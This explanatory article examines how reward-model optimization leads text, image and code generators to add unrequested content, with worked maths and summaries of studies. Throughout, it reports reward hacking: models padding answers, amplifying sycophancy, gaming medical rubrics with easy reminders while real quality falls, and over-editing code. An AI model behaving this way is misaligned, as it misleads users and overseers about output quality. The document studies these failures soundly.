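# Unrequested Content That Reward Optimization Adds to Text, Images and Code

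## What counts as content nobody asked for?

Generative models often return more than a request calls for. A chatbot adds background to a one-word answer, an image generator lights a plain subject dramatically, and a coding assistant rewrites a whole function to fix one line. Developers train most of these models, at least in part, to score well on a learned measure of what people prefer, and researchers have tried to determine how much of the extra content comes from that training. The answer depends on the medium and on what counts as extra, which isn't always obvious.

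*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple text example, in which several chatbots answer the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" One word is enough, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest model shown, answered only "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2's answer was also entirely correct, but it contained a sentence naming the planet, a bulleted list covering its diameter, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, and a closing sentence that named Jupiter again.

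Suppose a user asks an image generator for "a photo of a face", a request that almost any face would satisfy. The generator returns a woman in her twenties with symmetrical features and flawless skin, lit by a low golden sun. The picture meets the request, but the user asked for none of those details.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) provides the code case. A short Python function has an off-by-one error, meaning a boundary is wrong by one position, and changing one line fixes it. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code validates the inputs, converts data types, masks missing values and resamples a curve. It passes the same five tests as the one-line fix.

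### Additions, defaults and overrides

Unrequested content is material in an output, or a property of it, that the request neither states nor needs. It comes in three kinds.

An addition is extra content. Without the Great Red Spot, the answer about Jupiter still does its job, and so does the patch without the curve resampling. A default is a habitual choice on a point that the request leaves open. The woman's age is a default because the face had to have some age, so the choice can be changed but not deleted. An override is a choice that contradicts the request. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) describes one in portraits, where a generator steered by preference scores can produce an attractive face even when the user explicitly asks for an unattractive one. In text, five paragraphs in reply to a user who wanted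 one sentence would be an override.

The same output can be an addition or an override, depending on the wording of the request. Zhu and her colleagues' 60-line patch is an addition if the programmer wrote only "fix my function". If the programmer had also written "keep as much of the original code as possible", the same patch would be an override, which is a more serious failure because it goes against an explicit instruction.

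A word can also appear in a prompt without being a request for the thing it names. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, call the resulting failure over-realization. When they gave a generator the sentence "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", it put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner, though the user wanted only a fierce coach. The same thing can happen when a prompt rules an object out, places it only in a character's thoughts, or hides it from view, as with a letter whose writing faces its reader and not the camera. Drawing a dog in a park "without dogs" is an override rather than an addition like the tiger emblem, because it contradicts the prompt. Huang and colleagues suspect that the generator gives a mentioned object almost as much weight internally as a requested one. That explanation doesn't depend on reward, and unrequested content in general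 can have causes other than reward optimization.

### The literal request as a yardstick

Every output contains details that the request didn't specify. A portrait needs light, an answer needs a length, and a program's variables need names. Nearly all requests are underspecified in this way, so counting everything beyond the exact words of the request would count too much, and there is little point in objecting that the model filled a gap. The objection has to be to a pattern across many outputs. One young face is very weak evidence of a pattern, but if thousands of users ask for a face and nearly all of them get someone young, the generator has a default and it is reasonable to ask where it came from.

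Users also leave out things they need. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reserve the term underspecification for this more troublesome case, in which a prompt omits essential requirements and several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In their example, a developer builds a travel adviser on top of a language model, with instructions that cover tone, personal preferences and a ban on handling bookings, but not visas or bad weather. A user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. Neither the developer nor the user mentioned entry requirements, but a traveller who isn't reminded of them may have to turn back at the border. The request needs the reminder, so it is not surplus under the definition above. The same is true of import lines at the top of a program and of a warning about toxic fumes in an answer about mixing cleaning products.

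What people need varies, though. The visa reminder doesn't help someone planning a holiday in their own country, and Yang and colleagues accept that no task has a fixed list of requirements, since developers have different priorities. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes image users as people who start from an idea that may be incomplete and write a prompt that may lack details, hoping the picture will suit them. These users want the generator to add something they didn't specify, though it is harder to determine whether people like what it adds.

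Researchers have mostly limited disagreement over what counts by choosing narrow requests. Borisov and colleagues compare each reply with a "minimal sufficient answer", one that cannot be cut further without becoming wrong or unclear to an ordinary user. They rewrote or dropped prompts on which their reviewers kept disagreeing, but they still concede that response length has no universal gold standard. Zhu and colleagues plant each bug themselves in working code, so they know in advance that the smallest repair is to reverse the change that introduced it. They call changes beyond this over-editing. They apply the term only to local repairs, because a developer who asks for a new feature or a restructured program intends broad changes.

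Real software projects have no planted bug and often no single smallest fix, so Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, start from a finished patch. They undo one block of changed lines at a time and rerun the task's tests. If the tests still pass, they label the block unneeded. Tests check only part of what a program should do, and a block that can be removed without failing a test may still serve the developer's intent. Goel and colleagues therefore treat their count as an upper limit on the true excess, and they apply the same procedure to patches by human developers for comparison. They leave newly written tests out of the count. Nobody asked for those tests either, but a reviewer may well welcome them.

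Images have no equivalent of the one-word answer or the one-line fix. Every picture contains things its prompt doesn't mention, and some of them plainly belong. Huang and colleagues give the example of a plane at an airport. A more useful test for images is to compare them, for instance by looking at what one generator makes from the same prompt with and without reward optimization.

Whether content was requested is a separate question from whether it is correct. The facts about Jupiter are true and the 60 lines of code pass their tests, while a chatbot that answered "Saturn" would have made an error in the part the user requested. Fabricated facts, usually called hallucinations, can appear in requested or unrequested content. An invented date may be the reply to a question about dates, or it may sit in background that the user never wanted. Research on images uses the word more loosely.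 Huang and colleagues describe hallucination benchmarks in that field as measuring content that the prompt never mentions, whether or not it is true.

### How preference enters the training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It can then continue a document but has no settled way of answering a request. In supervised fine-tuning, developers teach it one by training it to imitate example answers to requests. If another model wrote the examples, the new model can pick up that model's habits by imitation, with no reward involved at this stage, so it is risky to blame reward optimization for every habit of a finished chatbot.

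A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same request and a label showing which one a judge preferred, but not why. Developers train a reward model on many such pairs to predict, with a single score, how much people would like a new output.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out how the score then shapes the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model, normally a copy of itself from before this stage. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. It works on the preference pairs themselves and trains the model to favour the preferred output over the rejected one, still measured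 against the reference model. (The mathematics of both methods matters for why additions appear, but the outline is enough to follow what they do.)

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model supplies the preferences instead of a person, and any biases it has go into the reward. For mathematics and code, developers can use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result, for example by running unit tests. These checks are objective, but Wang and colleagues point out that they are narrow. A reward based only on passing tests would be the same for a one-line repair and a 60-line repair if both pass.

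Reward hacking occurs when training raises a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues count wordiness and flattery among its forms. Unrequested content only partly overlaps with reward hacking. Training that produces longer answers is reward hacking if those answers score well merely because they look thorough, but not if they score well because they contain more of what the user needed. An observer can't tell which happened from the longer answer alone.

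### Rewards for image generators

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it, usually over many steps, until a picture remains. Developers can optimize for a reward by changing the generator's weights or by changing only how they sample pictures from it.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) changes the image generator's weights. Reinforcement learning for text relies on the probability that the language model assigns to a whole answer, but a diffusion model doesn't provide a comparable probability for a finished image. The paper's method, reward feedback learning, works without one. The generator runs to a randomly chosen late step and predicts the final picture from there. The reward model scores the prediction, and training passes a correction from the score directly back into the generator. The step must be late because earlier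 predictions are too rough for the score to separate good pictures from bad. The method also mixes in some of the original pretraining to keep the generator from overfitting to the reward.

*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) keeps the generator's weights frozen and searches for starting noise that leads to a high score, since different noise produces different pictures of the same prompt. It generates a picture, scores it, adjusts the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. To limit reward hacking, it combines several reward models and keeps the noise statistically close to ordinary random noise. The search starts from scratch for each image. A cruder method with the same aim is to generate a batch and keep the picture with the highest score.

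Noise optimization leaves the generator's weights frozen. If the prompt also stays the same, any change between the first picture and the last must come from the search for a higher score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to look for changes in attributes that a prompt leaves unspecified, such as the race or gender of "a doctor working at the hospital".

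### What the image reward models learned from

Four scorers recur throughout the research on images, and they learned from rather different judgments.

Kirstain and colleagues built PickScore from choices people made in a public web application. Visitors typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one. Mannering and colleagues quote the instruction, which was to click the image "you personally prefer". Kirstain's team used more than half a million of these examples to fine-tune CLIP, an existing model that represents images and text in a shared numerical form to measure how well a caption fits an image.

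The Human Preference Score (HPS) relies mainly on recruited annotators. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) gathered about 798,000 choices and again fine-tuned CLIP. Most of the prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts from real users. Many of these users had added style words such as "artstation" or the name of a popular illustrator, which the team removed with ChatGPT. The annotators ranked pictures by preference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings may reflect both how well a picture matches the prompt and how attractive it is, and that the two can conflict. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) enlarged the data to 1.17 million comparisons, adding newer generators, choices by users of the commercial generator Midjourney, and real photographs. They selected the training photographs with an automatic aesthetic scorer, keeping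 the top tenth in each category.

Xu's team built the scorer ImageReward alongside their training method and fitted it to about 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators. The annotators rated each picture for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the pictures by preference. Their instructions put less emphasis on personal taste than those of any other preference dataset that Mannering and colleagues consider.

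PickScore, HPS and ImageReward all score the prompt and the picture together, but each returns a single number, so an attractive picture can in principle make up for a poor match to the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor scores the picture alone. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes training it to predict how people would rate an image from 1 to 10 when asked how much they liked it. The first version began with 5,000 such ratings of AI-generated pictures. The predictor's only input is CLIP's numerical representation of the image, so a glowing sunset gets the same score whether the user asked for a sunset or a flat grey sky.

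## Why does optimizing a score add material to an output?

Reward optimization can turn a mild preference among annotators into something a model does almost every time, even when the reward model has learned that preference correctly. This follows from two formulas, one that converts comparisons into scores and another that describes the model that best balances a high score against closeness to the reference model.

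### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair records only which output won. To get a number out of many such records, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a hidden score, r, and makes the chance that output A beats output B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) points out.

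Researchers have measured real preferences for features such as formatting, but invented round numbers keep the arithmetic clear. Suppose annotators compare answers that are identical except that one uses a bulleted list, and they pick the list version 65% of the time. Solving the formula for the gap gives the logarithm of 0.65/0.35, or about 0.62. Call this bonus δ. The preference is weak, since the plain version still wins about one comparison in three.

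### From a score to a habit

Reinforcement learning then searches for a model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its reference probability, over the outputs that the new model produces. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference to increase its reward.

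At the best possible trade-off, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. That requires r(y) − β × log(new probability / reference probability) to be the same for every output y. Rearranging gives the standard solution:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. It cancels when we compare two outputs, so their odds change by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. Because this factor is exponential, a small gap can have a very large effect. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two outputs that start equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the better-scoring output becomes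 more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

The same reasoning applies to a feature that many outputs share. If an answer's score is its quality in all other respects, plus δ if it contains a list, the exponential splits into a factor for quality and a factor of exp(δ/β) for the list. When answers with and without lists score equally well otherwise, the quality factors cancel, and optimization multiplies the odds of a list by exp(δ/β).

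In the invented example, the reference model uses lists in 20% of its answers, or odds of 1 to 4. The optimum depends on β as follows.

| β | Odds of a list multiplied by | Share of answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 22 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 490 | 99% |

At β = 1, the multiplier equals the annotators' odds, 65 to 35. Halving β squares the multiplier. Only the ratio of δ to β matters, so scaling up the reward model's scores has the same effect as lowering β.

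None of the annotators wanted lists in 85% of answers, but the objective is to maximize the average score, not to reproduce the proportions in which people chose. If the list version wins 65% of comparisons, a model that always used a list would score higher on average than any model that mixed the two. Without the penalty, the optimal model would always use a list.

### Where the calculation is too simple

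The example gives every list the same bonus, but real bonuses vary with the prompt and the rest of the answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a version without that assumption. Optimization makes a trait more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the reference model's answers that have the trait than among those that don't. Because the exponential gives most weight to the top scores, a trait can become more common if a few answers with it score very high, even if most score worse than answers without it. The change approaches zero as the reference model becomes certain to show the trait or certain not to, and a trait it never shows can't appear at the optimum. In this account, the bias has to come from the reward, and optimization amplifies it.

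Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers also sampled several fresh answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't confirm the exact sizes the formula gives.

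The 85% is best read as an illustration of how steep the curve is, not as an exact prediction, because real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. A run that stops early will amplify less than the formula predicts. Training can also amplify more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a model can't represent the ideal distribution, a small β will push it to concentrate on a narrow range of outputs, because any advantage in reward eventually outweighs distance from the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces such concentration to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't cover habits that spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded them.

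GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two outputs earn the same reward, the optimum keeps their relative odds exactly as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In code, a reward for passing tests gives a short correct patch and a long one the same score. At the exact optimum, such a reward can therefore preserve a tendency to over-edit that was already in the reference model, but it can't by itself make a long correct patch more likely relative to a short correct one.

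### Why additions are favoured over omissions

Optimization tends to add material rather than remove it because of what scorers reward and what a model can easily produce. The mathematics itself is symmetric, so if annotators disliked lists, δ would be negative and optimization would remove them just as efficiently.

Wang and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey of reward hacking that a reward model has to compress many human criteria into one number, and that crude, easily detected signs of quality survive this compression better than subtle ones. They call these signs "survivor features" and include wordiness, deferential formatting and high-contrast artifacts in images among their examples. Adding more of these features is easier than reasoning better, so optimization makes them more common, which they call feature-level exploitation. This is a plausible way to organize the evidence,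 but they propose it as a hypothesis and don't test it experimentally.

More direct evidence comes from rubrics, which are checklists that an AI judge uses to score an answer by adding up points for the items it meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines rubrics in medical consultation, where a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn as many points as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision requires clinical reasoning that the model may not do reliably, while the reminder is easy to write and some version of it fits nearly any medical question. Adding reminders is therefore the easier way for a model to raise its expected score.

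The paper checks for this incentive before training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about one point, a rough indication of the noise. Naming an extra concrete item, with no analysis of it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference (+0.3), because the checklist had no item against it. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, so an answer that lost its key recommendation but gained a medical term could still score higher than the original.

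After training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote answers four times as long as before. Its score on the kind of checklist it had trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case. One of them was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text. An AI judge, not clinicians, did the scoring.

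Cutting the answers by 42% didn't change the physician-criteria score, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the same checklist items, with their wording unchanged, and awarding a group's points only if all its items held recovered a third of the loss. A model trained by imitation on the same data, without reinforcement learning, scored higher than the untrained model. Together, these controls suggest that the fall came from the way the reward added up points. In writing and general dialogue, however, judges who saw no checklist preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning.

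Checklists also tend to list what an answer should include and leave out what it should avoid. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), items that ask for something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight in their experiment, and answers went from satisfying 27.6% of these items to 42.5% over training. Performance on items that ask for something to be absent got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues link the gains to longer answers with more claims, but describe this evidence as correlational.

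Even a small bias in the scorer can lead a model to add material. *CoRe* (2026) describes a pilot of a language model that rewrites queries for a video search engine. The relevance scorer had a mild bias towards overlapping words, and the rewriter learned to append hedging clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The extra keywords raised the score on videos that users had clicked and left the score on the others almost unchanged. The system also cut each query to a maximum length before scoring it, so padding past the cut-off didn't affect the reward.

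### Selection, direct training and noise search

Developers can get the same amplification without reinforcement learning, most simply through best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. To continue the invented example, suppose 20% of drafts contain a list and the bonus for a list outweighs every other difference between drafts. The winner will contain a list whenever at least one draft does, which happens 59% of the time with four drafts and 97% of the time with sixteen. With a smaller bonus, other differences in quality can decide the winner, so lists become common more slowly. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n, like the KL formula, makes a trait more common if it is over-represented among the top-scoring drafts. The result is exact for best-of-n because selection involves no training that could stop short.

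Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same place by rearranging the formula for the optimum. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

The Z term is the same for both outputs in a preference pair, so it cancels from the gap. DPO puts the remaining gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model's own probabilities to make the annotators' choices likely. The preference for lists carries over, so a model that fitted the invented data perfectly at β = 0.2 would again use lists in about 85% of answers.

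That equivalence requires a model that can adjust the probability of every output independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example in which the model can't. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the training pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO makes the first more likely, so the second, which is the best, becomes less likely than it was before training. Average reward also falls, even with unlimited error-free data. What DPO amplifies can therefore depend on which pairs were collected.

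Image generators allow a third route, the search for high-scoring starting noise that ReNO uses. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) states the update in one line:

new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of the reward with respect to the noise

The gradient is the direction of change that raises the score fastest. If a scorer scores saturated colour higher, the gradient will point partly towards saturation whether or not the prompt mentions colour. This update rule has no β and, unlike ReNO, no penalty for moving away from ordinary noise. It also finds only a local optimum near the starting noise, so the exponential formula doesn't predict how far the picture will drift.

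### Over-optimization curves

Amplifying a feature may improve outputs at first and harm them later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model, then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

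The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues fitted the curve on samples of up to 1,000 outputs and used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000. Gold scores were better when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. In their setup, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model.

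They also showed that simple noise can't explain the fall in true reward. If a proxy is the true reward plus independent, well-behaved random error, selecting for higher proxy scores partly selects for error but still raises the true reward on average. A decline requires a more systematic error, such as the proxy overvaluing some feature.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model, a possibility that the original DPO paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), left open. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold reward. Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. This complicates the advice to keep β large, because a model that can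 change only a little may mainly change whichever feature is easiest.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item. As more outputs compete, the winner is more likely to have a score that overstates its quality. They prove that, for a family of methods that includes best-of-n, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because the true reward does not always end in decline, Wang and colleagues go too far when they call eventual decline a "structural guarantee" of optimizing a flawed score.

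*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimization the available data can justify. In the paper's model, the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, and the permitted KL divergence, K. It grows roughly with the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. This implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, which justifies only slightly more optimization. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, closely fitted the predicted dependence on M.

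In all of these curves, the problem is the gap between the proxy and gold scores, which more data narrows. The list habit in the invented example doesn't come from such a gap. Its reward model matched the annotators exactly, so a gold score built from the same annotators would keep rising as lists took over, and extra comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of δ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar distinction for annotators whose condition while rating skews their choices. Independent errors average out across many labels, but a shared bias can carry over into the reward model and change the odds of a response by the same exponential factor. The size of that effect in deployed systems is still unmeasured.

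## Which habits do text reward models pay for?

Optimization spreads a habit only if it raises the reward, so it matters which features raise a reward model's score without otherwise improving the answer. Early research concentrated on length. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that answers grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning, padded with repetition and empty phrases, and that length accounted for a large part of the apparent gains from training. The usual explanation was that annotators took length as a sign of thoroughness and reward models learned to do the same. Later studies have tested many more features, and some have found reward models that score longer answers lower.

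### Why researchers rewrite each answer twice

A counterfactual pair is two answers that differ in only one feature, such as length, so the difference in their scores measures the reward model's bonus for that feature. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers does not isolate a length bonus, because long answers may also be better researched or better formatted. Researchers usually make counterfactual pairs by asking a language model to rewrite an answer and change only one feature, but the rewriter tends to change other things too.

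*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem using a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typing errors to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. That comparison alone would suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. The result was still free of errors and also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because neither contains the typing errors.

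Their procedure, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), therefore ignores the original answer's score and compares the scores of the first and second rewrites. Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average effect if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own.

Length had a much smaller effect on leading reward models when measured with RATE than simple averages suggested. The RATE paper concludes that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of careless measurement. One reward model designed to correct several biases, including length, also reduced length bias less than it had appeared to, and may have started to penalize complexity.

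### An audit of five features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to test five features common in chatbot prose, which they illustrate with answers about the benefits of exercise. The long version pads the same few benefits with detail, and the structured version puts them in a numbered list. The version with jargon includes "hemodynamic homeostasis" among the benefits, and the sycophantic version calls the user's question insightful. The vague version makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

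GPT-4o wrote all the answers and rewrites for 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. The team generated questions for sycophancy that contained an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy. They used questions about language-processing research for vagueness, because a vague answer there is clearly a flaw.

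Four open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters scored the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged them. Three people also compared the answers in each pair, and the majority's choice was the human label. Most of the labellers were paid online workers in the United States and Britain, but three of the paper's authors labelled the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expertise.

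The audit reports two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the scorer and the human majority choose differently

A good reward model should choose answers with a given feature as often as people do, which needn't be half the time. The reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, close to an even split, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time. The gap was about as wide for length, with the reward models choosing the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and people in 33.7%.

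Miscalibration, the rate at which the reward models disagreed with the human majority, was above 50% for both vagueness and jargon, which is worse than chance. It averaged 39.4% across the five features.

With structure, by contrast, the reward models and people both chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and miscalibration was only about 15%. That low figure doesn't show that the reward models distinguished questions that suit a list from those that don't, because two judges who each independently picked lists 89.5% of the time would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

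The reward models chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people's choices on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. The chatbots acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. That gap matters for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which relies on such judges.

The human sample is small, with 85 to 98 pairs per feature left after Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and three-way splits. The human figure for length is based on 89 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Chance can't easily explain the gaps for length and jargon, but it could explain differences of a few points between features.

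People also disagreed with one another. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the score can't fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, which implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six. Even a scorer with ordinary human taste would therefore often disagree with the majority.

The rewrites for vagueness may have changed formatting as well. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labelled headings and the specific one is ordinary prose, so some of the preference for vagueness could be a preference for formatting. RATE can't correct for this, because the headings appear only when the rewriter is asked to be vague. In the appendix, the GPT-4o instruction for removing structure is actually an instruction to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, since people's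 strong preference for one version suggests that the pairs did differ in structure.

### From training data to score

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. This makes the audit partly a study of one dataset, but it also let Bharadwaj and colleagues look there for the source of the models' preferences. In the 2,500 pairs they examined, annotators preferred the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

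They then returned to the counterfactual pairs and measured how the amount of each feature correlated with the choices of the reward models and of people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. They concluded that reward models can turn weak patterns in the training data into much stronger preferences.

The rise from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the reward models is not direct evidence of this, because skew measures how often the structured answer wins, not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.64, almost the same as the invented bonus for lists in the previous section. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would score the list higher in every otherwise equal pair, for a skew of 100%. A high skew is therefore evidence that a bonus exists, but not of how large it is.

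*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives better experimental evidence that training data can cause such preferences. The researchers started with a clean dataset and added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer falsely marked as better. Bold-text pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, and list pairs made up 1.4%. The resulting reward model chose bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. So few examples were probably enough because only the formatting could explain their labels.

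Real voters also favour formatted answers on average. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons on a French chatbot arena, adjusting for which models wrote the answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning. The figure for lists was 16.8% when they were considered alone, but 6.6% after adjusting for other formatting, which often appears in the same answers. Emoji had a smaller association, about 4%. These are correlations in ordinary votes, so some of the bold answers may have won because they were better.

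### When the longer answer loses

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how length affects reward model scores using grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can become much longer and remain correct. For each problem they collected a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words), and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). They measured how often each reward model scored each correct version above the wrong answer. If length had no effect, the two rates would be equal.

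| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct answer is concise | Accuracy when the correct answer is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, shows the usual bias toward long answers. It did no better than chance when the answers were about equally long, so its 83.7% score reflects the extra words rather than any grasp of the mathematics. All four newer models scored lower when the correct answer was verbose, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by developers, who had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for long answers.

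Some of the drop may be due to the rewriting rather than the added length. Only the verbose answers were rewritten, and only once, so the comparison lacks the safeguard that RATE provides. If the rewriter also made the explanations clumsier, a reward model could reasonably have scored them lower.

The newer models don't always penalize length, either. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, scores rose with length for all five models, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. But these figures pool answers to different questions, so they have the weakness that led Reber and colleagues to develop RATE. Optimization chooses among answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

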